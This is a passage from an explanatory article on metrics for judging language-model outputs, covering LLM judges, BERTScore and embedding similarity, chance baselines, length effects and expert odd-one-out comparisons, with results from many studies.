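| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

"Exact match" here means substring matching, which accepts any response that contains a reference answer. Its results matched human judgments better than BERTScore's did on three of the four question sets. However, Badshah and Sajjad accepted any answer with a BERTScore of at least 0.5 and did not tune this threshold for each set. A better threshold might have narrowed the gap.

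In the same data, a metric could estimate a model's overall accuracy well while misjudging many individual answers. People accepted 67 percent of Llama's answers to AmbigQA. BERTScore accepted 63 percent and exact match only 42 percent, so BERTScore gave a much better estimate of Llama's accuracy. But its macro-F1 on those answers was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for exact match. BERTScore accepted many wrong answers and rejected many right ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the overall rate.

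Without the reference, the judge accepted far too many answers. On HotpotQA, people accepted 56 percent of Llama's answers, while the judge accepted 58 percent with the reference and 81 percent without it. On three of the four datasets, the judge without a reference did worse than simple string matching. TriviaQA was the exception, perhaps because the judge could already answer most of the questions.

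This test was a simplified version of G-Eval, with a verdict of right or wrong instead of a weighted score. The comparison also favored judges with a reference, since the students saw the reference answers and were told to base their decisions mainly on them. The judge models are now old, and newer ones should be able to answer more questions correctly without a reference, though perhaps not questions that are also hard for the answering models.

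Judges can make mistakes even when they have the reference answer. For a question about when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, the reference answer was November 24, 2024, and a model answered January 1, 2023. A judge accepted this answer, with the explanation that the date matched the information provided.

LLM judges seemed to do better when they explained their judgments. When Badshah and Sajjad told GPT-3.5 to give only a verdict, its agreement with people fell from a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 to 0.72, and 13 percent of its verdicts changed between runs. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for weighted scores, but those use the judge's uncertainty, unlike a single right-or-wrong verdict.

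### When the reference list is worse than the answers

So far, the reference answers have mostly been good. Two papers on university courses show what happens when they aren't. In *Examining GPT's Capability to Generate and Map Course Concepts and Their Relationships*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models list the concepts taught in 100 online courses. They scored the lists by string matching against the concepts in MOOCCube, a public collection of course data. Four experts also rated a sample of the GPT-generated concepts from 1 (irrelevant or wrong) to 5 (a core concept of the course), without using the MOOCCube list as the standard. They rated the MOOCCube concepts in the same way.

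The table shows the results when the models received the course descriptions and video subtitles. The reference list's F1 is 100 percent because it matches itself.

| Source of the concepts | F1 by string matching | Average expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| MOOCCube reference list | 100% | 2.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.4% | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 3.28 |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 3.57 |

The two measures disagree on five of the six possible pairs. They agree only that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini.

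Similarly, F1 generally rose as the prompt gave more details about the course, but the experts gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini their highest ratings when the prompt contained only the course title. A researcher who chose the prompt by F1 would have picked one that produced less useful concepts.

*Leveraging LLMs for Automated Extraction and Structuring of Educational Concepts and Relationships* (2025), an extended version of the study, traces the problem to how MOOCCube was built. A neural network extracted terms from the subtitles, and people then corrected the results. GPT-3.5 also tended to copy terms from the subtitles, which made its list resemble the reference. GPT-4o paraphrased more often, writing "Bayesian inference" for the reference's "Bayes theorem" and "unsupervised pattern discovery" for "clustering". The fuller prompts also included some seed concepts for each course. If these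 came from the reference list, copying them would have raised F1 directly.

Neither paper scored the lists by embedding similarity. Doing so would probably have given GPT-4o credit for some of these paraphrases and narrowed the gap with GPT-3.5. But it would still have given higher scores to lists closer to one that the experts rated below every model's output.

The experts' agreement with one another was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of only 0.09. The experts came from different fields, and some preferred broad concepts while others preferred technical terms. Fleiss' kappa also understates agreement on a rating scale because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5.

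Each average is based on about 800 ratings, from four experts who each rated ten concepts from each of 20 courses. Even the lowest-rated combination of model and prompt scored 3.08, well above the reference list's 2.68, and all four experts preferred the models' concepts. The models' lead over the reference list is fairly safe, but their order is less certain because they scored 3.61, 3.62 and 3.70 when given only the course title. The experts also rated each concept separately, so their averages resemble precision and are not lowered when a list misses an important topic.

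### How much a reference helps on open-ended writing

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reference is more useful for open-ended writing, even though two good texts can have almost nothing in common. Thirty-six expert annotators rated texts that nine language models wrote from 200 instructions. The instructions covered four tasks, from filling a gap in an existing text to writing a complete text from a short brief. The researchers then took pairs of texts and checked how often an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the same one as the annotators. The table shows the judge's agreement with the annotators with its full prompt and with one part removed.

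| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from a brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the scoring rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference lowered agreement more than removing the rubric did on all four tasks. The drop was largest on writing from a brief, the most open-ended task, where agreement fell to 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each task had 50 pairs. If so, the margin of error around 56 percent is about 14 points, and the judge may have done no better than chance.

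The reference probably showed the judge what professional writing of that kind looks like, so that the judge could tell a competent text from an excellent one. It can't have worked as a checklist, because a new text written from a short brief will share few details with it. A judge might also be able to use the experts' concept list as an example of the right level of detail and difficulty, while still accepting good concepts that aren't on it.

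This depends on having a good reference. Feng and colleagues started with professional writing and compared it blind with texts from three language models. In the 10.5 percent of cases where a model's text was better, they used that text as the reference instead. The MOOCCube concepts would have failed such a check, and a judge given them as an example might have learned to prefer the wrong kind of answer.

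## Comparison with chance scores and between models

Suppose a model's list of machine-learning prerequisites scores 0.82 against the experts' list. It's hard to tell whether this is good without a comparison, so it would help to know what other models score and what an irrelevant list scores, such as the prerequisites for running a prison. It would also help to know whether a gap of 0.01 between two models reflects better answers.

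A metric can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It may reliably separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones but give a good model and a mediocre one the same score. Or it may rank models consistently for a reason unrelated to quality, such as answer length.

### Pairing answers with the wrong questions

Researchers can measure a chance baseline, the average score of irrelevant answers, by shuffling the answers and scoring each one against the references for a different question. Shuffling doesn't change the answers' length or style, so answers scored against the references for their own questions can beat the baseline only through their content.

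In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as "What is the least stressful job?" Five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model refused to answer, which left 11,528 of 15,000. All direct replies to a question served as references, with a median of 14 per question. People wrote the replies in September 2025, after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

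For cosine similarity, the researchers averaged the scores over all the replies to a question. For BERTScore and ROUGE-L, they followed common practice and kept only the score for the closest reply. The table shows the averages in percent.

| Metric | Range across the five models | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3–86.6 | 84.3 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |

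The BERTScore of 86 percent for agreement with the Reddit users is only slightly above the 84 percent for answers to other questions. The cosine similarity is only 29 percent, but that is six times the chance baseline. The gap between real and shuffled answers, measured by Cohen's d, was about 2 for cosine similarity and 0.8 for BERTScore precision.

When it came to telling the models apart, the two metrics changed places. The models' cosine similarities lay within 0.6 points of each other, and d was below 0.1 for every pair of models. On BERTScore precision, d reached 0.63. (For these comparisons, d is the average difference between two models' scores on the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.)

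Krishnappa and colleagues call this a tradeoff and suggest that it comes from how the embedding models are trained. Training for sentence similarity pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart, so five relevant answers to one question get nearly the same embedding. This is plausible, but they didn't compare embedding models with and without such training.

### Rescaling against the baseline

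The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), acknowledges that the raw scores fall in a narrow range and offers a formula to make them easier to read:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the average BERTScore of a million pairs of random sentences from the web. A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. For the language model used in *RECOM*, the published figures imply a baseline of about 0.817. The highest raw F1, 0.866, therefore becomes

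(0.866 − 0.817) / (1 − 0.817) = 0.27

Rescaling stretches the scale without changing the order of the models or the correlation with human ratings.

The shuffled answers in *RECOM* should then score about 0, but they scored 0.14, apparently because the researchers kept only the closest reply. Even an irrelevant answer will slightly resemble at least one of dozens of replies. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged over all replies instead, the rescaled chance score was almost exactly 0. Keeping only the closest reply also raised the chance score for cosine similarity, from about 5 percent to between 17 and 20 percent.

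Best-match scores for lists of concepts have the same property, because an irrelevant concept is more likely to have a near match in a longer reference list. A published baseline for random sentences can't account for this, so it is safer to shuffle the study's own answers and score them with the same formula. With the shuffled score of 0.8425 as the baseline, the highest F1 in *RECOM* becomes 0.15 instead of 0.27, and the lowest becomes 0.07.

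Each model may also need its own baseline. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) measures how well language models recover the names that programmers gave to parts of their code. Two unrelated names written by programmers had an average cosine similarity of 0.306. Shuffling the names each system had produced gave substantially lower baselines, because models and programmers choose different kinds of names. Against the 0.306 baseline, one system would have appeared to do no better than chance, although it was clearly above chance.

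### Answer length and the ranking of models

BERTScore precision appeared to rank the five models in *RECOM*, but the ranking closely follows the length of their answers.

| Model | Average words per answer | Rescaled BERTScore precision | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 16.9% | 28.7% |
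| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 16.7% | 29.2% |

Precision measures how well a reply covers the words of the answer. When asked what it does first after waking up, Falcon3 wrote "Brushing my teeth." Among many replies, one may well be nearly the same, which gives a precision close to 1. It is rare for any reply to cover all of a 30-word answer that adds a reason and an alternative.

To control for length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line predicting score from word count across all five models' answers, then compared the differences between actual and predicted scores. They used a single line because fitting one for each model would have subtracted that model's average and erased every difference between models. With length controlled, the largest d on BERTScore precision was 0.09 instead of 0.63, and on F1 it was 0.11 instead of 0.53. For MoverScore, another embedding measure, it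 fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

This kind of correction can remove too much. If people prefer short answers to casual questions, Qwen2.5 deserved part of its lead, and the correction would remove that part too. In that case, though, the researcher could have ranked the models by word count alone.

An experiment with photograph critiques shows the effect of length more directly because it changed the length while keeping the model the same. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) had nine models critique 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum and compared the results with three human critiques of each photograph. When the prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, the models' rescaled BERTScores ranged from 0.055 to 0.103. Gemma 4, whose critiques averaged 122 words, scored highest. When the prompt asked for 20 to 45 words, Gemma 4 scored 0.175. This increase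 was larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models under the longer limit. Gemma 4's cosine similarity changed much less, falling from 0.648 to 0.618.

### Insensitive metrics or equally good models

Cosine similarity may have failed to separate the five models in *RECOM* because it can't detect differences in quality, or because the models differed little in quality. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. All five models are small and of similar size, and nobody ranked them independently. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show whether any of the metrics tracks quality. The possibility that the models are about equally good also weakens the claim of a tradeoff, since a metric should give equally good models equal scores.

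Three LLM judges from other developers gave similar results. For 1,000 of the questions, they rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how well it reflected the Reddit replies. Real answers averaged 4.1 to 4.6 for relevance, depending on the judge, while shuffled answers averaged 1.2. For reflecting the replies, real answers averaged 2.9 to 3.2 and shuffled ones 1.1 to 1.2. The models differed little on this second rating, with no d above 0.16. For relevance, the largest d was between 0.40 and 0.57, but the judges gave higher ratings to models with longer answers, whereas BERTScore precision was higher for models with shorter ones.

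The three judges agreed closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for the other rating, but half of the answers they rated were shuffled. Judges can easily agree that "Brushing my teeth" is a bad answer to a question about stressful jobs. High agreement on such answers is weak evidence that they would agree on which of two relevant answers is better.

A fairer test of a metric needs models that clearly differ in quality. The photograph study comes closer, with models ranging from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.5. Four LLM judges compared critiques from six of the models with human ones and chose the more useful critique in each pair. On average, the judges preferred GPT-5.5's critique to the human one 94 percent of the time, but Qwen2-VL-7B's only 34 percent of the time. Yet both models had a BERTScore of 0.099, and their cosine similarities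 were 0.649 and 0.621, respectively.

BERTScore therefore missed a difference that was clear in all four judges' ratings. Cosine similarity did better than the small gap suggests, because each of the four strongest models scored higher than each of the five smaller ones. But the scores of 0.649 and 0.621 alone give little indication of how differently the judges rated the two models. Style may have partly influenced the judges' ratings, and the study has no human preferences to check them against.

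Embeddings can separate models much more clearly when the reference is close to a gold answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, answers had an average similarity of 0.10 to the answer keys of random other questions. When different models answered the same question, the answers an LLM judge accepted scored 0.345 higher on average than those it rejected. In the SemScore study by Aynetdinov and Akbik, cosine similarity also ranked 12 models of very different quality almost as people did. The results in *RECOM* are therefore weak evidence that cosine similarity can't rank models in general, though they do show that a good score against chance doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

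### What the prerequisite scores can show

Le and Abel, whose machine-learning example appears in the earlier sections, tested 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 3,196 skills. They took the skills and their prerequisites from ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations, to build the benchmark ESCO-PrereqSkill. The models received each skill's name and description and returned a list of prerequisites. The table shows five of the models.

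| Model | BERTScore F1 (rank) | Whole-list similarity (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.835 (1) | 0.711 (3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.826 (3) | 0.712 (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.824 (4) | 0.605 (13) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.817 (10) | 0.714 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.811 (13) | 0.638 (11) |

Le and Abel conclude that the best models' lists closely match those of the experts. The F1 scores alone can't support this, because the study has no chance baseline. All 13 scores lie between 0.811 and 0.835, close to the 0.817 that the *RECOM* figures imply for random sentences. The lists may still have been better than chance. Le and Abel don't name the language model behind their BERTScores, and the formula they print is the best-match one, so the right baseline could be much lower.

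Whole-list similarity gives better evidence that the lists were relevant. The scores ranged from 0.605 to 0.714, while the chance baselines for sentence embeddings in *RECOM* and the medical study were 0.05 to 0.10. The baseline for skill lists is probably higher, since words such as "management" and "basics" appear in many lists, but it is unlikely to reach 0.6.

That baseline is also fairly easy to beat. For example, the reference list for the skill "supervise correctional procedures" consists of correctional procedures, legal regulations in corrections, staff management and safety protocols. A model could score well above chance by repeating the skill's name. A tougher test would score the skill's name as if it were an answer, or swap lists only between related skills, such as machine learning and data analysis.

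In the photograph study, Ghiasvand and colleagues also had the models write critiques from only the title and description of a post, without the photograph. With the main prompt, the cosine similarity between these critiques and the human ones was 0.54 to 0.61, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 when the models saw the photograph. Most of the similarity came from the text of the post and the usual style of a critique.

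The ranking of the 13 models is even less certain than the relevance of their lists. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores in the ESCO study is about 0.2, so which model is best depends heavily on the metric. The second and third models on F1 differ by 0.0006. With 3,196 skills, the larger gaps are probably not due to chance, but the study gives no standard deviations, so readers can't calculate d or judge whether the gaps matter.

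Gemini 2.0 Flash had the fourth-highest F1 but the lowest whole-list similarity. Le and Abel suggest that it matched surface wording without truly understanding the concepts. The scores can't establish this, since BERTScore also counts paraphrases as matches. List length might be a simpler explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-highest precision and the second-lowest recall, which is what a short list of safe concepts would produce. Across all 13 models, precision varied three times as much as recall, and the F1 ranking almost exactly matched the precision ranking.

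Le and Abel don't report how long the lists were, so the explanation is untested. Anyone with the models' answers could test it by counting the concepts in them, and could also use them to compute a chance baseline. But finding out which model gives the most useful prerequisites would require human ratings or a test of what students need.

### Comparing people with each other

For an open-ended question, the similarity between different people's answers is a more realistic target than a perfect score, because two experts would rarely write the same answer.

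Human-written texts can score low against each other. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 303 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. On rescaled BERTScore, where 100 means a perfect match, human reviews scored only about 12 to 18 against other human reviews of the same paper. A program that scored 15 would therefore produce reviews about as close to the human ones as those are to each other, even though 15 is far below 100.

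People agree more when the task leaves less room for choice. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the experts who listed T-cell types scored 0.92 against each other. Agreement on lists of prerequisites probably falls in between, since most experts would include linear algebra but might disagree about data structures.

With both reference points, a researcher can work out how far a model has come from chance to the human level:

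progress = (score − chance baseline) / (human similarity − chance baseline)

For example, suppose that shuffled lists of prerequisites score 0.78 and two experts' lists score 0.86 against each other. A model that scores 0.82 is then halfway between chance and expert agreement, and one that scores 0.83 is five eighths of the way. The real figures for ESCO are unknown, but we can do a similar calculation for names in computer code. Unrelated names had a similarity of 0.306, and synonyms that a reviewer would accept had only 0.428, so a gain of 0.06 covers about half the distance between them.

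Models can score above the human level, however. In the photograph study, human critiques had a cosine similarity of 0.514 to other critiques of the same photograph, while all nine models scored between 0.59 and 0.65. Part of this lead came from an uneven comparison, because Ghiasvand and colleagues matched each model critique with the closest of three human critiques but each human critique with the closest of only two. When they used two for both, the models still scored 0.56 to 0.61.

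The models seem to have scored higher by covering nearly every topic. Composition came up in 48 percent of human critiques and in at least 97 percent of each model's. A critique that covers every topic will share something with whatever a person chose to write about, whereas two people may choose different topics. Similarly, a standard list of prerequisites could be closer to each expert's list than the experts' lists are to each other, without being more useful to a student.

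Two people also rated how similar in content a model's critique was to a person's, for 150 such pairs. The average rating was 2.6 out of 5, between "mostly different" and "half similar". They didn't rate pairs of human critiques, so it isn't clear whether those would have seemed any more alike.

The system whose text is most similar to human text isn't necessarily the best one. Teo and colleagues tested four reviewing programs, and AgentReview's reviews were the most similar to the human ones. But when GPT-4.1 estimated each paper's score from the text of AgentReview's reviews, the estimates had correlations of only 0.17, 0.01 and 0.20 with the human reviewers' scores at the three conferences. The researchers' own program wrote reviews that were less similar to the human ones, but its correlations were 0.45, 0.43 and 0.59. The programs used different language models, so their designs may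 not explain the whole gap.

To find the human level for prerequisites, at least two experts would have to write lists for the same skills independently. The ESCO benchmark has only one list per skill. A second list for a few hundred of the 3,196 skills would probably be enough for a useful estimate.

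## Experts choosing the odd one out

A person who rates how alike two texts are has to decide what each number means. Suppose two teachers compare a model's list of machine-learning prerequisites with three other lists. One rates the similarities 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the other rates them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the lists in the same order, but averaging their ratings mixes two scales. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares how people and language models judge the similarity of words, identifies this mismatch as a weakness of numerical ratings. A teacher's standard may also drift over a long session, for example after a run of very similar lists.

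An alternative is to show experts three texts and ask which one differs most from the other two. This requires no rating scale, and the answer also identifies the most similar pair. In an example from *VICE* (2022), people see a suit, a flamingo and a car. Anyone who picks the car as the odd one out has also chosen the suit and the flamingo as the most similar pair.

People still disagree on such questions. A common variant fixes one text as the reference and asks which of two others is closer to it, so a random guess matches another person's answer half the time. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), 18 online workers answered questions of this type about the names of reptiles and tools, and on average they agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time. Even a very good metric therefore can't match everyone.

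### Testing a metric on the same choices

The same test works for a similarity metric. It scores all three pairs and chooses the text outside the most similar pair. In the machine-learning example, using invented similarities, "probability theory" and "probability and statistics" score 0.85 with each other, and each scores 0.45 with "linear algebra". The metric chooses "linear algebra", which counts as a hit if the expert chose it too. An LLM judge can answer the question directly.

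Random guessing is right a third of the time. With 300 triplets, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a metric needs roughly 39 percent accuracy to be clearly better than guessing. Only the order of the three similarities matters, so a metric whose scores all fall in a narrow range, like BERTScore, has no disadvantage.

Researchers can also turn the choices into a similarity score for each pair:

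similarity of A and B = triplets in which neither was the odd one out / triplets that contain both

If A and B appear together in ten triplets and the experts pick the other text in seven of them, the score is 0.7.

### The IDEAlign study

Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, used this method to test 36 automatic measures on two kinds of comments by teachers.

- **Mathematical reasoning.** Eleven math teachers read transcripts of four lessons for grades 6 to 8 and wrote notes on what the students' words showed about their understanding. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote two sets of notes per transcript. Ten other math educators, each with more than eight years of experience, then made 640 odd-one-out choices.
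- **Essay feedback.** Thirty-two English teachers and four language models commented on 18 student essays. Seven English teachers, all but one with more than eight years of experience, made 458 choices.

The math educators had to compare the underlying ideas, and the English teachers had to compare what each comment asked the student to change. Both groups had to ignore style, tone and length. Each expert worked for three to five hours at $50 an hour, for a total of about $2,550 to $4,250. The 640 choices cover at most about a third of the possible triplets, since fifteen sets of notes on one transcript form 455 triplets, or 1,820 across all four transcripts.

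Instead of counting hits, Nam and colleagues compared probabilities. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of experts who picked each text, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the metric's probabilities, then

Hellinger distance = √(1 − √(p₁q₁) − √(p₂q₂) − √(p₃q₃))

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Nam and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, but we can infer something about this from the distances. On the math notes, guessing with equal probabilities had a distance of 0.650 with no variation between triplets. The formula gives this value, √(1 − √(1/3)), when all the expert answers to a triplet are the same. Ten educators are unlikely to have agreed every time, so it seems that only one expert answered each math triplet. On the essays, guessing had a distance of 0.493, which means that several experts answered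 at least some triplets and sometimes disagreed.

The 2025 preprint of *IDEAlign* also reports how stable the similarity ranking is. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the experts' choices, used each sample to rank all the pairs by similarity, and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.812 for the math notes and 0.906 for the essays. The samples share many of the same choices, so these figures don't measure how well the experts agree.

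### Results for word overlap, topic models, embeddings and judges

The table shows the distances from the published study and the preprint's Spearman correlations between each method's ranking of pairs and the experts' ranking. Lower distances and higher correlations are better. LDA and BERTopic are topic models, which describe each text by its mix of topics.

| Method | Math distance | Math correlation | Essay distance | Essay correlation |
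|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.650 | – | 0.493 | – |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.650 | 0.360 | 0.449 | 0.373 |
| LDA | 0.639 | 0.278 | 0.476 | 0.155 |
| BERTopic | 0.619 | 0.491 | 0.495 | 0.416 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.652 | 0.012 | 0.489 | 0.195 |
| MPNet embeddings | 0.650 | 0.133 | 0.484 | 0.487 |
| cpt-text-large embeddings | 0.652 | 0.071 | 0.482 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.618 |

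The LLM judge came first on every measure. Nam and colleagues put the advantage of LLM judges over the older methods at 9 to 30 percent in the preprint, based on the correlations, and at 11 to 18 percent in the published version, based on the distances.

The distances make embeddings look worse than they are because of how the researchers turned similarities into probabilities. The probability that a text is the odd one out is the similarity of the other two texts divided by the sum of all three similarities. In the machine-learning example, "linear algebra" gets 0.85 / 1.75 = 0.49. If the experts all pick "linear algebra", the distance is 0.55, even though the metric also ranks it first by a wide margin. A metric with this distance on every math triplet would score slightly worse than GPT-4.1, whose 0.541 includes all its mistakes. Cosine similarities are usually closer together than these.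 With similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, a correct choice has a distance of 0.64, almost the same as guessing.

The correlations avoid this problem, and they confirm that embeddings failed on the math notes. All 16 embedding models had correlations between −0.07 and 0.13, well below that of word overlap. On the essays, however, the best embedding model's correlation was only 0.055 lower than the judge's.

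The judge's lead on the essays also depended on its settings. Its distance rose from 0.374 to 0.444 when the temperature went from 0.2 to 0.8. Adding background information to the prompt increased it to 0.455, slightly worse than word overlap. Neither change made much difference on the math notes. In the preprint, Nam and colleagues tested four judges on both datasets. Asking for the odd one out worked better than asking for a similarity score or a yes-or-no answer in seven of the eight cases.

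Experts also rated how hard each choice was. GPT-4.1 picked the same text as the experts on 71 percent of the easy math triplets and 44 percent of the hard ones. An appendix gives 73 and 35 percent, apparently from a smaller sample. On the hard essay triplets, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each matched the experts' choice only 25 percent of the time, below the one third expected from guessing, but there seem to have been only about 20 of these triplets. Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

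Nam and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to decide which texts people should check, rather than to replace them. They compared the quarter of texts that experts most often picked as the odd one out with GPT-4.1's top quarter. The overlap was 87 percent for the math notes and 62 percent for the essays, compared with 25 percent for a random selection.

### Same topic, different idea

Texts about the same lesson or essay share a topic, so the experts' choices depend on finer differences. Consider three invented comments on a student's essay:

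- A: "Your conclusion repeats the introduction. Explain why the issue matters."
- B: "End by telling readers what is at stake for them."
- C: "Your conclusion repeats the introduction's spelling mistakes. Correct them."

An English teacher would pick C, because A and B ask for the same change and C asks for proofreading. But A and C share most of their words, so an embedding model could easily pick B.

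Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, found a real case of experts and an embedding model disagreeing about which statements by Danish politicians were similar. Experts arranged 20 statements at a time on a canvas, with similar ones close together. They put a complaint about heavy central regulation of municipalities closer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality, because they saw the Budget Law as an example of central regulation. The best of 32 embedding models put the complaint closer to the statement about social inequality.

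On three sets of statements, the best models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The gap was 16 to 27 points of Krippendorff's alpha, which corresponds to 8 to 13 percentage points in the share of matching choices. For statements about responsible AI, the experts agreed with each other on about 82 percent of the comparisons and the best model agreed with them on about 69 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. The experts could consider all 20 statements, whereas a text's embedding stays the same whatever the text is compared with. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because a single fixed map built from the experts' own choices matched them better than any embedding model did.

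Shared wording can also hide a reversed opinion, as it hid negation in the controlled tests. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) had GPT-4o write two versions of each person's opinion, one with the same view in new words and one with the opposite view in much the same words. On 875 of these deliberately difficult triplets, four embedding models rated the version with the same view as closer to the original only 6 to 48 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

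Nam and colleagues suspected that writing style also distorted the embedding similarities. They took the two math notes with the lowest average similarity and rewrote both more formally. Their similarity rose by 17 to 82 percent across five embedding models, while GPT-4.1's score rose by 5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2 percent. This is weak evidence about style, because it comes from one pair of notes and the rewriting changed more than the style. Both new versions begin with "Students are debating", and one turns a claim that students made into an open question.

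Extracting the ideas before comparing them might help. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), GPT-5 summarizes each story's theme, course of action and outcome, and the researchers embed the summary instead of the story. For essay feedback, a language model could first restate each comment as the change it requests. That might remove differences in style, but if the model misread a comment, the error would carry over into the score.

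### Comparing designs for a milk frother

Engineers face a similar problem when judging whether a set of designs contains different ideas or variations on one idea. *A Picture or a Thousand Words* (Keeler, Fuge and colleagues, 2024) used ten student sketches of milk frothers. Fifteen members of university design labs, mostly undergraduates, saw one sketch as a reference and chose which of two others was more similar to it. They answered all 360 possible questions, and the majority choice became the standard.

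Seven graduate students described each sketch in words, and the researchers averaged the embeddings of their descriptions. MiniLM, a sentence embedding model, matched 67 percent of the human choices, and GloVe, an older word embedding, matched 64 percent. Guessing would match 50 percent. The small difference between the models is weak evidence that MiniLM is better, because all 360 answers depend on the distances between just ten designs.

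A perfect score was impossible because some majority choices contradicted each other. For example, people might find design 1 closer to 2 than to 3, design 2 closer to 3 than to 1, and design 3 closer to 1 than to 2. No set of distances can satisfy all three. Even a map that the researchers fitted directly to the human choices matched only 82 percent of them.

Word choice seems to have caused some of the errors. One design used a bicycle to power an ordinary stirrer. People grouped it with the other stirrers, but the embeddings placed it far from them, probably because few other descriptions mentioned a bicycle. Every device frothed milk, but only some descriptions included the word "milk", and those without it also looked different.

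The comparison was also uneven, because people judged the sketches while the embedding models had only the descriptions. Adding images didn't solve this. The later journal version, *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (Keeler, Fuge and colleagues, 2025), reports that text embeddings matched the human choices better than embeddings from models that also handle images.

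### Similar ideas can be wrong

Odd-one-out choices measure whether texts express similar ideas, not whether those ideas are correct or useful. One of the math notes reports that students thought 1,000 times 100 was "one thousand one hundred". Suppose two teachers write that the class understands powers of ten, and a third points out this mistake. The third note is the odd one out, but only it would help the class. Similarly, a list of machine-learning prerequisites that includes calculus would stand out from two lists that omit it.

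The choices also don't show how large a difference is. Experts have to pick one text whether the three are nearly identical or completely unrelated. The similarity score for a pair therefore depends on the other texts in the set. Two rather different lists of machine-learning prerequisites would score close to 1 if all the other lists were about cooking, but much lower if they were all about machine learning too.

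## How the choice of human panel changes the result

How researchers set up a human panel affects the standard it produces, whether its members rate answers on a scale or pick the odd one out. University lecturers would probably mark down a list of machine-learning prerequisites for leaving out calculus. Online workers who have never studied the subject might not notice the omission, and might prefer the list with the clearest wording. A metric that agrees with one of these panels may not agree with the other.

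### Setting up a panel

The result of a human evaluation can depend on who rates the answers, how many raters each answer gets, what the instructions say, whether raters see each other's scores and how researchers combine the scores. In SummEval, the collection of news summaries that Liu and colleagues used to test G-Eval, three summarization experts and five crowdworkers rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 among the crowdworkers but only 0.41 among the experts. When the experts rated the summaries again after seeing each other's first scores, their alpha rose to 0.71.

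Seeing other people's scores helps raters catch their own oversights, but it also encourages them to defer to each other. Three experts who agree after seeing each other's scores give less independent evidence than three who reached the same score separately.

The instructions can cause trouble even when everyone gets the same ones. SummEval instructs raters to look for formatting problems and capitalization errors when they score fluency, yet all the summaries are in lowercase. Haldar and colleagues found an alpha of −0.42 between the experts and the language model Gemma 3 on fluency, and they suspect that their rubric's wording on formatting contributed. If the experts overlooked the lowercase letters and Gemma 3 didn't, it would have marked down nearly every summary, which would lower alpha even if it ranked the summaries sensibly.

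The result also depends on how the panel's scores are combined. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, compared an older judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, with the SummEval experts on relevance. The Spearman correlation was 0.39 when they used the experts' median rating for each summary and 0.48 when they used the mean. Medians of whole-number ratings are often tied, and using the mean breaks some of those ties.

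### One judge, two panels
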